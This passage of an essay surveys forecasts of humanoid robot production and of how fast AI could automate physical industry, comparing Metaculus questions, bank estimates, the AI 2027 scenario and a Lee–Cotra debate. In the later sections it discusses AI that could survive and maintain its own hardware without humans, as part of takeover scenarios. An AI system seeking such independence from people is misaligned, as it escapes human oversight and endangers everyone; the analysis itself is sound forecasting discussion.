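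These forecasts rest on very few people, and when only 16 answer a question, a few newcomers can move the result a lot. In June, the forecast for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, with 19 forecasters. By October, four more people had joined and the forecast date was six months earlier. Even the forecast for four-legged robots in war, which has the most forecasters, moved by seven percentage points in one week. Forecasters may also rely on company targets. They predict 500 million drone deliveries worldwide, the same number Amazon alone expects to make each year by the end of the decade.

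Older questions on the site show wide uncertainty. In October 2025, Metaculus (2024) forecast that a reliable, general household robot would arrive in August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. The chance of a general-purpose robot under $20,000 before 2030 was 45 per cent at the time and had reached 74 per cent by July 2026.

Some forecasts look too high when compared with shipments. By October 2025, 23 people had answered Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), and they forecast sales of 3.5 million humanoids for household tasks before 2031. If shipments keep doubling every nine months from their rate in the third quarter of 2026, makers will have shipped about 4 million humanoids for all purposes by then. For that forecast to be right, nearly nine in ten of them would have to go to homes, but most buyers now want humanoids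 for performances, research and collecting data.

### What banks and investors expect

Bank of America expects the world to have 3 billion humanoids by 2060, nearly as many as there are people with jobs today, according to Fortune (2026). The growth this requires is slow compared with the production estimates. Makers shipped around 55,000 humanoids between the start of 2025 and September 2026. Getting from there to 3 billion takes almost 16 doublings, or one every 2.2 years until 2060. If the number doubled every nine months instead, it would reach 3 billion in about 12 years. The forecast therefore implies either a long slowdown or a long wait before robots are good enough. Fortune notes that the bank acknowledges technological, regulatory and economic hurdles.

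In early 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast a $38 billion market for humanoid robots by 2035, according to Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026). At $20,000 each, that would buy 1.9 million robots a year. If shipments kept doubling every nine months, they would reach that level around the spring of 2030, five years before the bank's date. But the doubling can continue only if robots become useful to far more buyers.

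All these forecasters can gain from interest in robots. Banks earn fees when robot makers sell shares and commissions when clients trade them, Activant Capital is an investor, and market researchers such as Counterpoint Research sell reports to the industry. This gives them more reason to publish a high forecast than a low one, though it doesn't make their forecasts wrong. Counterpoint's forecast of factory use in 2027 already looks too high.

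Share prices are not much better as forecasts. Figure AI raised money at a $39 billion valuation after shipping about 150 robots, according to Activant Capital. FANUC, which has installed more than a million industrial robots, was worth about $36 billion. Investors would pay that much for Figure even if they thought it would probably fail, as long as success would make it worth many times more. The price also doesn't show when they expect that success.

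State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* describes an error in the other direction. Its forecasters say they were right about the product but wrong about investment, which roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025 although the robots had not yet proved themselves with customers. They now track contract renewals, how often people must step in and maintenance costs, which are better signs of demand than funding.

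### Three years or several decades

Scenario writers describe a sequence of events instead of forecasting one number at a time. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI could then have automated enough of the economy by 2030 to survive without people, which leaves about three years for the physical build-up. By the time the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, though he still considered 2027 the single most likely year.

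The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, expects a similar milestone to take far longer. In a discussion published by Asterisk, he and Ajeya Cotra of the research organisation METR debated when AI could maintain and expand its own hardware if every human died. Cotra thought AI would more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance of AI managing it within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. Lee also gave the estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to mass use.

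The fast and slow accounts disagree about the extent to which better AI can shorten physical work. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow progress in AI, and construction times and regulations to slow automation of the economy. Together, these bottlenecks would make the change gradual, over decades, because AI would have to automate chip factories before it could improve much further.

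*AI 2027* rejects the first part, arguing that smarter researchers can get more out of the same computers. AI would then be far more capable than people before most factories were automated. But it would still need factories, and three years is enough only if it can get them built, approved and running much faster than people do.

Lee thinks those steps would still take years. His main example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. Six years earlier, after seeing the robots at George Mason University, he had written that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major hardware breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human support and low profit margins held them back. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but they still need years to spread.

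These are useful examples of how long it takes to make a working machine profitable. But investors have much less reason to hurry with a robot that saves a few dollars on a lunch delivery than with one that could do most manual jobs. Low margins would be a smaller obstacle for the more capable robot, though repairs could be just as difficult.

Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate from a steady trend of production doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but said nobody can predict when a robot will become durable enough. If each robot worked for only a week before going back to the factory, keeping 10 million at work would take 520 million repairs or replacements a year.

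Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run every industry. He thinks restarting chip production could take decades if everyone in the industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, because so much knowledge exists only in workers' heads. AI that learned any job from a few demonstrations would largely solve this problem, provided it learned from those workers while they were still there. Cotra expects that companies would train AI on such work because it would be profitable, or that AI would work things out by trial and error.

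The production estimates make 2030 look just about possible but unlikely. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on the work of tens of millions of people. If the demand jump came at the end of 2027 and humanoid production rose to 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible, makers might by then have built some 4 to 6 million robots. These could do the work of 16 to 24 million people if they worked around the clock at human speed. They would also have to be in the right places. As Lee points out, if AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, somebody or something has to work at that mine.

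The scenario in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* falls between the two. Between 2028 and 2030, its household robots reach roughly the stage Waymo's taxis had reached in 2025, reliable enough for real customers but not yet widespread. The scenario assumes that AI companies are still short of data, so they compete for users whose activity supplies more of it. If the shortage ended, that reason for a slow start would disappear, but robots would still take time to build and repair.

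### How much such forecasts are worth

Kokotajlo has a better record than most people who write about AI. In a scenario from August 2021, he anticipated chatbots that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. His team acknowledges that he also got many things wrong. His successes were mainly about software and chip policy, so they are weak evidence of how well he can predict the speed of construction. Lee's mistake about delivery robots is more relevant, and he has since become more cautious.

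Superforecasters earned their title by predicting events such as elections and conflicts, mostly over months or a few years. Nobody knows whether that skill carries over to an economy in which machines can do most work. Forecasters can check their judgement by seeing whether events they considered 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Sarma and colleagues point out that research on advanced AI has too few resolved forecasts for such a check.

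Conditional forecasts are even harder to test. Economists see an 86 per cent chance that AI in 2030 will fall short of the rapid scenario, and if it does, no one will be able to score their forecasts of growth and employment in that scenario. If the rapid scenario does happen, the first results will arrive when governments and companies most need good forecasts, and the forecasts for 2050 can't be tested for another 20 years.
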